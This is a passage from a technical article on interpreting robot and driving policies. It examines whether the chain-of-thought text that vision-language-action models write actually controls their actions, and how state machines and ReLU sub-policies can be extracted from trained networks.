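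The best sign that the text has some control over the robot is what Ai and colleagues call verbal coaching, in which a person talked the robot through a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one instruction at a time. The person supplied the order of the steps, which the policy had not learned for this task. The high-level model can then learn from the coaching data to give the instructions itself. However, coaching doesn't measure how much each instruction contributes, because once the robot is holding the potato in front of an open air fryer, the policy may be able to tell what to do next from the images alone. Measuring the contribution would require giving the policy different subtasks in the same scene and comparing the robot's movements.

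### Embodied chain-of-thought

In embodied chain-of-thought, one model writes the plan and then produces the action. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed order: a rephrasing of the task, a plan, the current subtask, a short movement command, details of the visible objects, and the action. The model generates each part with the earlier parts in its input, so the action can depend on all of them.

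For the block-and-tray task, the plan would stay the same throughout: reach for the block, grasp it, carry it to the tray, release it. The more detailed lines would change:

| Steps | Subtask | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | reach for the block | move forward and down |
| 25–31 | grasp the block | close the gripper |
| 32–54 | carry the block to the tray | move up and right |
| 55–60 | release the block | open the gripper |

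This is a labelled segmentation that the policy writes as it acts. The upper levels of such text change slowly. In 1,110 recorded episodes, Duan and colleagues found that only 8.4% of the plan changed from one time step to the next. Their method reuses the previous step's text and generates the parts in parallel, which cut the time per step from 5.0 to 2.2 seconds in simulation. Average success rose from 70.3% to 80.0%, so the policy can evidently act well on text that is one step old.

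The text marks subtask boundaries better when the policy writes more often. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepThinkVLA, a manipulation policy that writes new text before every chunk of ten actions. On the 60-step trajectory, it would write at steps 1, 11, 21, 31, 41 and 51. Release lasts from step 55 to step 60, so the text written at step 51, while the robot was still carrying the block, would have to cover the release too.

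A policy can also determine when it writes. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that generates actions until it produces a marker that starts a new passage of text. The marker works like a termination condition. The new text lists the whole plan, the parts already completed and the next step.

### Two routes from observation to action

Write *o* for the observation and instruction, *z* for the text and *a* for the action. A policy that writes first has the form

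*P*(*z*, *a* | *o*) = *P*(*z* | *o*) · *P*(*a* | *z*, *o*)

The last factor contains *o* as well as *z*, since the robot still has to see where the block is. But the network can also use the images and instruction to choose a skill without using the text.

Suppose the policy must choose between closing and opening the fingers. Let *t* be 1 if the text calls for a grasp and 0 if it calls for a release. Let *v* be 1 or 0 depending on which of the two the images and instruction suggest. The network computes

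score = *w* · *t* + (1 − *w*) · *v*

and closes the fingers if the score is above 0.5. In the demonstrations, the text matches the scene, so *t* = *v* and the score equals *t* whatever the value of *w*. A policy that ignores the text (*w* = 0) fits the demonstrations exactly as well as one that relies on it completely (*w* = 1). The difference appears only when the text and the scene disagree. If someone changes the text from "grasp" to "release" while the images still suggest a grasp, the score falls from 1 to 1 − *w*, and the fingers open only if *w* is greater than 0.5. A real network is more complicated, and its equivalent of *w* may be different for the name of an object and the name of a skill.

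The usual training objective doesn't require a policy to use the plan it writes when choosing actions, even if the plan is correct. Wu and colleagues add a loss for predicting the labelled text to a loss for predicting the demonstrated actions. A network can reduce both losses by learning to write correct plans and, separately, to produce correct actions from the images.

If a policy produces its action before its explanation, the explanation cannot affect that action. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, trained OpenVLA, a VLA with a seven-billion-parameter language model, to produce the action first. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 69.2% of trials, compared with 67.1% when it wrote the text first. In their example, a robot puts a book on a shelf, and the text lists moving to the book, grasping it, moving it to the shelf, placing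 it and releasing it. The text is identical in both orders, so a person who read only the text could not tell whether it could have affected the action.

A version without any text scored 62.0%, so learning to write explanations may have improved the actions even though the explanations came too late to influence them. The comparison is only approximate because the 62.0% comes from another publication.

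When a policy states a correct plan but takes a wrong action, the plan may still have influenced the action. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the text was 100% accurate on familiar tasks, and most failures came from the actions. In one case the text named the soup as the object to pick up, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. The network may have selected the cream cheese from the images, or it may have directed the gripper toward the soup inaccurately.

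Wu and colleagues respond by sampling several action sequences, simulating each one, and having a separate vision-language model pick the sequence whose outcome best matches the text. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. Changing the text can then change what the robot does, but the control comes from the selector. The policy's weights stay the same, and the selector can't help if none of the sampled sequences follows the plan.

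### Stopping the text early

Duan and colleagues tested dependence on the text by making the policy act before it had finished writing. If the full text has *N* parts, let *A*ᵢ be the action that the policy produces after only the first *i* parts, and *A* the action after all of them. Their measure, action faithfulness, is

*AF*ᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the two actions' components. If the early action is (3, 0) and the final one is (1, 1), the score is 2 + 1 = 3. A high score means that the missing text would have changed the action.

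Over 1,000 steps of simulated manipulation, the score was notably low when the policy had written no reasoning, so the action it chose was close to the one it chose after writing its full reasoning. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because the policy started from OpenVLA, which acts without writing. If so, the original route from images to actions survived the later training.

An average over many steps could still hide a real influence. The block-and-tray task has 60 actions but only four choices of skill, so text that mattered only at those four points would barely raise the average. A high score would also be ambiguous, because text that breaks off in the middle is an unusual input and may change the action regardless of the text's meaning. Replacing the text with a different, complete passage avoids this problem.

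### Replacing the text in manipulation

Trinh and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene with the same objects. The images therefore can't reveal which task the robot should perform. They swapped object names, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box", for example. They applied the swap to the instruction, to the policy's text, or to both, and ran 600 episodes in each condition:

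| Instruction | Text before the action | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | the policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | the policy's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| Swapped | the policy's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | what the policy writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The bottom two rows have the same wrong instruction and the same starting states. Restoring the correct text raised success on all ten tasks, by 47.8 points on average. If the text had no effect, the chance of all ten improving would be about one in a thousand. The restored text was the only input that still named the right object, so the actions must have depended on it.

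But even with the correct text restored, success remained 38.0 points below the clean runs. Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points because they expected the text to carry nearly all the information about the target object. The gap varied a lot between tasks. Restoring the correct text raised success at turning on the stove from 3.3% to 90.0%, but raised success at putting the wine bottle on the rack only from 0% to 10.0%.

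The wrong instruction probably causes some of the remaining failures, since it can affect the actions without passing through the text. Trinh and colleagues caution that the gap may also partly reflect harm from giving the policy two conflicting texts and the way they inserted the restored text, which doubled the markers around it. They checked the insertion at a single state, where it changed the first action only slightly. Part of the 47.8-point gain may also come from removing the wrong text rather than supplying the right one. A run with the wrong instruction and no text would separate these effects.

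Five recorded episodes of the stove task suggest that the scene can override the text. The instruction was correct in all five, but the text named a different object. In two episodes the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed. In the other three it named something absent, such as milk, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. Five episodes are weak evidence, but the other LIBERO task sets fit the same pattern. Those tasks depend less on language because the scene or the fixed type of goal narrows the options, and swapping names in the text lowered performance by 3.2 to 6.2 points, compared with about 20 on LIBERO-Goal.

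All of this concerns which object the robot acts on. The swap changed only the object names, so a passage about turning the stove's knob became one about turning the cream cheese's knob. Trinh and colleagues also tried shuffling the sentences and reversing words for direction, among other changes, and none did as much damage as swapping the objects. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as sensitivity to object references but not to spatial terms or the order of the text, although order is essential to a description in terms of skills.

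Karnik and colleagues examined DeepThinkVLA's statements about grasping. In one case, the policy generated text saying that the cream cheese was in the gripper, when it wasn't, and that the next step was to place it in the bowl. When they replaced this with text that described the arm as still approaching and called for picking up the cream cheese, the action chunk barely changed.

They then corrected text on a larger scale. They trained a separate model to estimate, from the images and the words so far, how likely the finished text was to be correct. When the estimate was low, their method favoured next words that raised it. The share of correct statements rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for whether the robot held the object, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for the next action. But task success remained largely unchanged over 1,509 simulated episodes.

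In the block-and-tray task, this could determine whether the robot recovers from a missed grasp. An engineer who saw the text "carry the block" while the robot's hand was empty could change it to "grasp the block", but a policy like DeepThinkVLA might still move on to the tray. Its text substantially affects which object it chooses when that choice depends on language, but has much less effect on which skill runs next.

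Other policies may depend on their text more. According to Trinh and colleagues, human corrections to the text in the original embodied chain-of-thought experiments raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. They also cite a test that paired the text of another policy, GraspVLA, with the wrong instruction. GraspVLA completed the task in the text in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. How much the text controls the robot's actions therefore has to be measured for each policy, and separately for objects and skills.

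### Replacing the text in driving

Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a driving model. They kept the images fixed and replaced its text with one passage that always recommended turning right. The F1 score of its navigation decisions, such as "turn left", fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. In a separate task, where the model had to produce a path as a series of waypoints, a fixed passage about steering towards a parked car raised the average waypoint error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

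The large effect may come partly from copying, since the model's text usually ends with a decision in words and the answer repeats it. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only the direction words, which lowered the F1 score to 16.80%. They conclude that the model follows the reasoning. But a model that copied the final direction word would also give the reversed answer, so this test can't rule out copying.

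Waypoints are harder to copy from a sentence, which may be why they changed so little. But the path test was also weaker. Steering right towards a parked car may have been roughly correct in some scenes, and reversing the direction words changed only some of the texts in this task.

In another driving model, the text clearly does affect the path. Karnik and colleagues describe a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 was turning left and faced a yellow left-turn arrow, but planned to drive on because the light for going straight was green. When they replaced its text with text about the arrow, the model planned to slow to a stop, and the path's error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. Correcting the text during driving cut the collision rate by 30.4% on 300 difficult simulated clips. The same correction method left DeepThinkVLA's task success almost unchanged.

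These driving results show control over a car's path, which gives little reason to expect control over a robot's hand. A car's path follows fairly directly from a decision such as "stop" or "turn right", whereas "grasp the block" leaves most of the movement unspecified, including the contact with the block.

### Training the text and the action to agree

If a policy's text can fail to match its actions, an obvious remedy is to reward the policy for keeping them consistent. Foutter and colleagues did this for driving, after finding that ordinary training left the two only loosely connected. On 200 samples, they compared a version of the Alpamayo driving model trained on annotated demonstrations with one that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked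 which version produced the more accurate path.

Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text improved too, but the overall relationship between text and path was inconclusive. Nobody replaced the text in this comparison, so it can't establish how much the path depended on the text.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies. The policy's text has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre. Pinocchio checks five links:

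- from the image to the description;
- from the description to the justification;
- from the justification to the manoeuvre;
- from the manoeuvre to the path;
- from the justification directly to the path.

Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels for training the critic. On a sample of 100 texts, its judgements agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving policy with a reward that included both Pinocchio's scores and the accuracy of the path.

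On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61.4% of the resulting policy's outputs were consistent on all five links, compared with 57.5% for a policy rewarded for reasoning like an expert and 43.4% for one rewarded only for an accurate path. Foutter and colleagues report these differences as gains of 4% and 18%, meaning percentage points. The resulting policy's path error was about 4% higher than that of the policy rewarded only for an accurate path. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final outputs, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini scores consistency.

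Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose a robot always closes its fingers at the right moment, using only the images, but writes "grasp" in only 70% of those cases. Training could raise consistency to 100% by teaching the policy to write "grasp" every time it closes its fingers. The actions would be the same, and *w* would still be 0. Training could also raise consistency by making the fingers follow the text, but the critic scores only whether the text and action match, so it rewards both solutions equally.

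Foutter and colleagues also tested the policy on 66 scenes they had edited to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. Its text and path were both appropriate and aligned with each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes. The hazards were in the images, so they could have changed the path even if the text had no effect on it.

The consistency training therefore made the text match the action better, but these results don't show that the text controls the action more. Researchers could settle this with the mediation test by overwriting the chosen manoeuvre and checking whether the path follows the new text more often after the training than before.

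## Extracting state machines and sub-policies from a trained network

Many trained policies have no skill code that researchers can read, and they don't output subtasks. Researchers have tried two ways of finding discrete structure in these policies after training. One fits a state machine to the policy's histories, meaning the observations and actions up to each step. The other uses the weights to divide the network into simpler sub-policies.

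### When two histories share a state

A Mealy machine is a controller whose memory is a finite set of states. It has a start state, a list of input symbols and a list of outputs. In state *q*, with input *c*, it produces the output *λ*(*q*, *c*) and moves to the state *δ*(*q*, *c*). For a robot, the inputs are kinds of observation and the outputs are actions. In a probabilistic Mealy machine, *λ* and *δ* give probabilities over outputs and next states. A Moore machine is simpler because its output depends only on the state.

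When the fingers are loosely around the block in the tray, a Mealy machine can close them if it is in a "grasping" state and open them if it is in a "releasing" state. The state therefore corresponds to the running option, and the transition function *δ* combines the termination condition with the policy over options.

Under the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two histories count as the same state if and only if they produce the same outputs after every possible continuation. Take a machine that outputs 1 when it has received an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s, and 0 otherwise. The histories *a* and *b* both produce 0 but belong to different states, because one more *a* gives 1 after *a* and 0 after *b*. The histories *a* and *abb* share a state. The machine needs four states.

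Dana Angluin's L* algorithm finds these states by questioning a system. It keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation it has tried, and proceeds like this:

1. Ask for the system's output after each history followed by each continuation. Histories with identical rows provisionally share a state.
2. Extend each history by one input. If the extended history has a new kind of row, add a state.
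3. If two histories have identical rows but differ after the same extra input, add a continuation that separates them.
4. Propose a machine. A teacher either accepts it or supplies a sequence that the machine gets wrong, and the algorithm adds that sequence to the table and continues.

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, work through the even-number example. The first proposed state machine has only two states and wrongly outputs 0 after *bb*. Adding that sequence shows that *a* and *b* need separate states, and the algorithm ends with all four states.

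### How ENAP builds a machine

Robot recordings can't answer L*'s questions, because they contain only the sequences that happened. Their images and motor commands are also continuous, whereas L* expects a short list of symbols. Pan and colleagues' method, ENAP, adapts the algorithm to both limits:

1. An encoder turns each observation into a feature vector. A clustering algorithm groups the vectors, and each cluster becomes an input symbol.
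2. A recurrent network, which updates a memory at every step, reads the actions and symbols so far and summarises them in a vector *h* with 64 components. It learns to predict the next action and the next symbol. A further loss keeps *h* steady while the symbol stays the same and moves it away when the symbol changes.
3. The adapted L* begins with one state and looks up what followed similar histories in the recordings. If the next *h* isn't close enough to that of any existing state, it becomes a new state.
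4. For each state and symbol, the machine stores the average recorded action and how often each next state followed.
5. The machine then has to trace a set of test trajectories, matching their symbols and roughly matching their actions. Where it fails, the histories up to that point become new states. A last step merges states that belong to one stable phase.
6. A small network, the residual network, learns to correct the machine's average action.

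The robot's action is then

*a* = *m*(*q*, *c*) + *r*(*q*, *o*, *m*)

where *m* is the average action stored for state *q* and symbol *c*, *o* is the encoded observation, and *r* is the correction.

In a small grid world where two recorded routes split at one cell and rejoin at another, ENAP produced a machine that splits and rejoins in the same places. The same-future rule requires the machine's branches to rejoin because what happens after the second cell doesn't depend on how the agent reached it.

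In general, though, ENAP only approximates the rule. Two histories share a state if the recurrent network, which is trained to predict one step ahead, gives them similar vectors. The loss in step 2 also separates histories wherever the symbol changes. When Pan and colleagues removed this loss, the machine broke into fragments with many spurious transitions, so some of the tidiness of ENAP's phases comes from the loss.

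### Learning a policy and describing one

ENAP can learn a new policy from human demonstrations. In this case, the encoder starts from a general-purpose vision network, and ENAP alternates between rebuilding the state machine and training the residual network. The resulting policy has a skill choice built in, and there is no earlier policy for the machine to describe. ENAP can also start from the rollouts of an existing policy and reuse its encoder, in which case the machine might reveal something about that policy.

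Pan and colleagues tested both uses on two simulated tasks. The source policy here is one they built to perform the tasks reliably, with shaped rewards or motion planning:

| Policy | Stacking two cubes | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Source policy | 98.3% | 86.7% |
| ENAP, from the source policy's encoder | 98.8% | 85.6% |
| ENAP, from demonstrations | 76.0% | 63.2% |
| π0, a VLA | 73.4% | 51.6% |

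As a way of learning from few demonstrations, ENAP does well. With about 25 demonstrations of each of three tasks on a real arm, it scored 88%, 94% and 94%, compared with 59%, 76% and 65% for a fine-tuned π0.5, and it has 23 million parameters where π0.5 has 3.4 billion. (The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/17, which suggests 17 attempts per task, so one attempt is worth about six points.)

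The most relevant test for interpretation used FLOWER, a pretrained VLA, on CALVIN. One task was a fixed sequence of five subtasks, such as rotating a block and moving a slider. In the other, later subtasks depended on earlier ones, such as opening a drawer before putting a block inside. FLOWER completed all five subtasks in 90.6% of trials on the fixed sequence and 15.9% on the dependent one. The policy that ENAP derived from FLOWER did so in 96.8% and 28.2% of trials, with 571 million parameters instead of 947 million. The comparison may favour ENAP, because Pan and colleagues collected about 400 trajectories for each simulated task but ran FLOWER from its published checkpoint.

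These gains mean a better policy but a less accurate description of FLOWER, since a faithful copy would have failed about as often as FLOWER on the dependent sequence. ENAP kept FLOWER's encoder but replaced the part that produces actions with a state machine and a new two-layer network, so the success rates are those of a different policy.

### The machine's share of the action

Even within the new policy, the machine may contribute very little. Nothing in ENAP limits the size of the correction. Suppose the residual network learns

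*r*(*q*, *o*, *m*) = *g*(*o*) − *m*

for some function *g* of the observation. The robot's action is then *m* + *g*(*o*) − *m* = *g*(*o*), and the machine is as idle as a skill code that the low-level network ignores. The training loss doesn't rule this out, because it penalises only errors in the final action and untidy clusters.

In Pan and colleagues' branching task, a robot had to pick up a Lego brick that could start in either of two places. The extracted state machine has two paths out of its grasping state, one for each place. According to Pan and colleagues, the residual network implicitly determines which path is taken. It moves the arm based on the image, and the next observation then fits only one path. The state machine's transition at this branch therefore reflects a selection already made by the residual network.

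They also measured the squared error of *m* against the true actions on the peg task. The error was high for the machine from the best policy, which they interpret as a sign that the machine captures coarse intent and doesn't overfit. The high error also means the residual network had more to correct.

The paper's best evidence for the state machine is the robot's recovery from failure. When the Lego brick was badly aligned, the robot kept adjusting it until the image matched the start of insertion, which fits the loop at the machine's "align" state. But a residual network could also produce these adjustments from images of the misplaced brick. Removing the loop and repeating the trials would show whether the loop is responsible. The state names are even weaker evidence, because GPT generated them from representative images of each cluster.

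One way to express the machine's share of the action is

*S* = 1 − (average of ‖*a* − *m*‖²) / (average of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²)

where *a* is the robot's action and *ā* is its average over all steps. If actions have an average squared distance of 4 from *ā* and of 1 from *m*, then *S* = 0.75. A score near 0 would mean that the machine predicts the action no better than a constant does, and that the residual network supplies nearly everything that varies.

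As further checks, a researcher could run the robot with *r* set to zero, or switch *q* while keeping the image the same. Since *q* also feeds the residual network, the second check would have to be repeated with *q* switched only in *m*. Pan and colleagues don't report any of these checks.

### Different encoders, different machines

On the peg task, Pan and colleagues extracted a different state machine with each of three encoders. They regard the best abstraction as the one that leads to the best performance, and on that view the differences are expected.

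If the machine is supposed to describe a policy, the differences may arise because the policies behind the encoders work in different ways, or because the clusters depend mostly on which features each encoder captures. In the second case, the machine would reflect the encoder more than how the policy chooses actions. Running ENAP with two encoders on rollouts from one policy would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would hold the policy fixed.

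Another result suggests that appearance has some influence on the branches ENAP finds. With six starting positions for the Lego brick, it found three branches, grouping positions that lie along the camera's line of sight. This grouping may be an efficient way to control the arm, since Pan and colleagues describe the grouped positions as similar in movement as well as appearance. A person would probably have identified only one skill in this task.

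### What would count as agreement

The formula for *S* can also measure whether a machine describes an existing policy. A researcher would record the original policy's actions as *a*, give the machine the same observations, and compare *a* with *m*. The comparison has to exclude the correction *r*, because a flexible enough residual network could reproduce the original actions with any machine, including one with a single state.

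That single-state machine is a useful baseline because it stores one average action per symbol and has no memory of phases. If it scores 0.80 and the full machine scores 0.82, nearly all of the agreement comes from clustering the images, not from the states.

High average agreement could also hide errors at the few steps where the skill changes. Agreement therefore needs one separate score for those steps and another for situations that are rare in the rollouts, such as a missed grasp.

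Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted a state machine from a trained recurrent policy by making its memory and observations discrete. They collected the policy's memory vectors and trained a small network to compress each vector into a code whose components are all −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the vector from the code. They did the same for the observation features. They then inserted both networks into the policy, so that its memory and observations had to pass through the codes, and ran it to record which code followed which. The result is a Moore machine, which a standard algorithm can shrink to the smallest equivalent one.

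On small synthetic tasks with a known correct machine, the method recovered it in nearly every setting. On Atari video games the outcome varied:

| Game | Original score | Best score with codes, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | States in the smallest machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 3 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,430 | 6 |
| Breakout | 773 | 85 | 423 | 8 |

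The Pong machine needs no memory, because each observation leads to the same action whatever came before. The Bowling machine plays a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what is on the screen. In Breakout, the player must press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the machine never did. The original policy rarely encountered that situation, so the compressors had not learned to preserve it.

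Fine-tuning the modified network to match the original's action probabilities makes it less clear that the extracted state machine describes the original network. The Pong network needed almost no fine-tuning. In Breakout, the network with the codes inserted scored at most 85 before fine-tuning, so the state machine that scored 423 comes from a network whose behaviour had changed substantially.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the smallest machine is often hard to interpret. Shrinking a machine preserves its outputs but can merge states with different meanings, so one state of the small Pong machine covers several quite different moments of play. They instead kept the large machine, collapsed its long unbranching stretches, and examined the decision points, the states where the next state depends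 on the observation.

Pong's large machine had a single decision point, reached once per round, that led to one of three loops of moves. The choice depended on a tiny difference in where the ball appeared in odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues deleted branches one at a time and kept each deletion if the score did not drop. In Pong, a single loop was enough. They could delete every decision point in all seven Atari games they studied without lowering the score, including 102 in one Space Invaders machine. These games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves could always succeed. In a pole-balancing task with random starts, two decision points remained, and both made sense because they depended on how far the pole leaned and how fast it was falling. In a simulated lunar lander task, 184 of 195 remained.

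Task success does not show that an extracted machine matches the policy. The machine with three loops and the machine with one both win at Pong 21–0, but only the first matches what the policy does. A person who saw only the pruned machine would learn that observations are unnecessary for winning, and might wrongly conclude that the policy ignores them.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that a recurrent network running at fixed numerical precision is already a finite-state machine, so the challenge is to find a compact one. A memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each, for example, has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible settings. The paper proves properties of the controllers it extracts, but the proofs carry over to the neural networks only under additional conditions. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits its controllers to match a recurrent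 policy's decisions as closely as possible on sampled trajectories. This does not establish how well they match the policy outside those trajectories.

Some state graphs are meant to describe only a robot's observed behaviour. In *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs*, Mitrevski, Ramirez-Amaro and Dean (2026) use a vision-language model to caption successful executions and a language model to turn the captions into a graph of stages, which a monitor can compare with new executions. They say explicitly that they do not interpret the policy's internal decisions. It is also safest to read ENAP's machines as descriptions of behaviour until somebody measures how closely they agree with the source policy.

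### Cutting up a ReLU network

The other approach needs no fitting. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input *z* when *z* is positive, in which case the unit is on, and outputs 0 otherwise, in which case it is off. For a given set of on units, every step of the computation is linear, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula.

Suppose a small network controls the vertical speed of a robot's hand while it picks up a block. It receives the distance *d* from the fingertips to the block in centimetres and the force *f* on the fingers in newtons. It has two hidden units:

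*h*₁ = max(0, *d* − 5)  and  *h*₂ = max(0, *f* − 1)

Its output is

upward speed = −0.5*h*₁ + 2*h*₂

Two units have four on-off patterns, and each gives its own formula:

| Units on | Where the pattern holds | Upward speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | *d* ≤ 5, *f* ≤ 1 | 0 | *d* = 3, *f* = 0 gives 0 |
| *h*₁ only | *d* > 5, *f* ≤ 1 | 2.5 − 0.5*d* | *d* = 15, *f* = 0 gives −5 |
| *h*₂ only | *d* ≤ 5, *f* > 1 | 2*f* − 2 | *d* = 0, *f* = 3 gives 4 |
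| Both | *d* > 5, *f* > 1 | 2*f* − 0.5*d* + 0.5 | *d* = 15, *f* = 3 gives −1 |

With only *h*₁ on, the hand descends towards the block and slows as it gets near. With neither on, the hand stays still, which gives the fingers time to close. With only *h*₂ on, it lifts. These patterns look like parts of reach, grasp and carry because the weights in this example were chosen to produce that resemblance. The last pattern, with both on, has no obvious name. It occurs when the hand feels a force while the block is far away, perhaps because the hand has gripped something else, and its formula is the sum of the descending and lifting rules.

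A sub-policy is one of these formulas used as a policy on its own. It matches the network exactly where its pattern holds. For example, at *d* = 15 and *f* = 0, the network and the *h*₁ formula both give −5. The two can differ elsewhere, as at *d* = 3, where the network keeps the hand still but the *h*₁ formula gives 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and raises the hand.

Some units can also be fixed while the others switch as usual. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) represents the network as a tree in which each branching node tests whether one unit is on, each leaf holds a linear formula, and each subtree is a sub-policy. This tree is an exact rewriting of the whole network, unlike the decision tree in SkillTree, which chooses among skills. With one hidden layer, every unit can be fixed on, fixed off or left free, so *n* units give 3ⁿ sub-policies, including the original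 policy. The two-unit network therefore has 9, and a network with six units has 729.

### Choosing sub-policies with the Levin loss

Alikhasi and Lelis turn each sub-policy into options by running it for a set number of steps, from 1 up to the length of the longest successful sequence. Unlike an action chunk, such an option reacts to what happens while it runs. But its termination condition is only a step count, and it may start in any state, including states where the original network would not produce its on-off pattern.

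With 729 sub-policies and a longest sequence of 40 steps, there would be 29,160 options from a single trained policy. To choose among them, Alikhasi and Lelis ask which ones would help a beginner who acts at random. The Levin loss of a successful sequence is the number of steps such a beginner should expect to take before reproducing it:

loss = length / (probability of making all the right choices)

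If a sequence takes *n* decisions with *k* equally likely choices at each, the loss is length × *k*ⁿ. Adding an option can reduce *n*, because one decision then covers several steps, but it also increases *k* by one.

Their worked example is a sequence of six states, *s*₀ to *s*₅, with length 6. Option A leads from *s*₀ to *s*₂, and option B from *s*₁ to *s*₄. Suppose there are also two single actions:

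| Available choices | *k* | Fewest decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions only | 2 | 5 | 192 |
| Single actions and A | 3 | 4 | 486 |
| Single actions and B | 3 | 3 | 162 |
| Single actions, A and B | 4 | 3 | 384 |

Option B is useful because it replaces three decisions with one. Option A isn't useful by itself, and adding it to B makes matters worse because an untrained agent that starts A at *s*₀ passes the point where B could begin. Checking every set of options would take far too long, so Alikhasi and Lelis use a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the option that lowers the loss most and stops when no option lowers it. They score each option on tasks other than the one it came from, because a sub-policy will do well on the sequence its own network produced.

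They tested the options in two grid worlds, using policies with six hidden units. As Alikhasi (2024), in *Sub-Neural Policies*, explains, networks this small made it possible to evaluate every sub-policy, so that a poor result could not be blamed on an incomplete search. For the first test, they trained policies on three 9 × 9 grids with one wall each, then gave the selected options to new agents in a 19 × 19 grid with four rooms. When the start and the goal were in rooms that didn't adjoin, only the agent with these options learned an optimal policy. In one episode it needed 10 decisions in place of 39. An agent that received the complete trained policies as options did well when the start and the goal were in the same room, but not in this harder version, so cutting the policies up did help. (For every method, Alikhasi and Lelis dropped the worst 6 of 30 runs, so the results describe the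 better runs.)

In the second test, moving to a neighbouring cell required a code of four actions, such as 0, 2, 2, 1 to go down. On the smallest grid, the options matched these codes almost exactly, although the algorithm was not given the boundaries between moves. On a 4 × 4 grid, one option produced whole moves. Another produced only a fragment. Using it twice could move the agent up, but it could also finish a move left and begin a move up. The Levin loss favours fragments that fit in many places, whether or not a person could name them.

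### Exact pieces without skills

A policy's on-off pattern meets part of the definition of faithfulness that ENAP's states may not meet. The pattern is internal to the network and determines which linear formula the network uses to compute its action. As the earlier proof showed, any function that assigns states to options can be used to rewrite a policy, but the assignment given by the on-off pattern comes from the network's weights.

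The pieces are exact, but they don't necessarily correspond to skills. In the two-unit network, neither unit is on during a grasp. If the hand later opened over the tray, the force would fall below 1 newton with the block still close, and again neither unit would be on, so grasp and release would share a pattern. The pattern can also change when the behaviour doesn't. Suppose we add two identical units, max(0, *d* − 12), with output weights of 1 and −1. They cancel, so the hand moves exactly as before, but the descent now has two patterns, one on each side of 12 centimetres.

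The selected options reflect the original policy less closely than the patterns do. The Levin loss measures how much an option would help a new agent, so minimizing it may select a sub-policy that works well only outside its own pattern, where the original network would have acted differently. The grid-world results are therefore evidence that trained networks contain reusable material, but not that the networks were using those options.

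The most serious limit is the number of patterns. A hidden layer with 32 units has up to 4.3 billion patterns and about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ sub-policies. Many patterns never occur, and a 60-step rollout can visit at most 60, so a researcher could record only the ones that occur and check whether they change at steps 25, 32 and 55. But a pattern may well change in the middle of a reach, and the researcher would then have to decide which patterns to group together, as with any other segmentation.

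*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) approximates a trained policy with a separate linear rule in each of several regions, giving up exactness to get fewer pieces. For a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the method produced three regions, and a person can follow a trajectory through them on a plot. The number of regions is not a property of the original policy, because it depends on a setting for how far apart the regions must be. On a simple navigation task, a minimum distance of 0.3 gave nine regions and 0.6 gave three.

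State machines scale better to large networks, because their size depends more on how varied the policy's behaviour is than on how many units it has. Koul and colleagues extracted a three-state machine for Pong from a policy with 32 memory units. State machines can also represent memory, whereas the ReLU method, in the form Alikhasi and Lelis tested, applies only to networks that take just the current input. The exact ReLU method can't be applied to VLAs without changes, because a transformer's attention layers multiply activations by one another, so fixing which units are on no longer leaves a linear formula.

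## Subgoals inside sequence models trained on actions

The exact ReLU method does not work with attention layers, but researchers can still read and edit a transformer's activations. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) read and edited the activations of sequence models, which predict the next action from the whole history of observations and actions. They trained the models on recordings of agents with hidden subgoals and looked for those subgoals in the residual stream. They next trained small controllers to change the subgoal, and then a larger network that had to discover the subgoals by itself.

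### Two worlds with hidden subgoals

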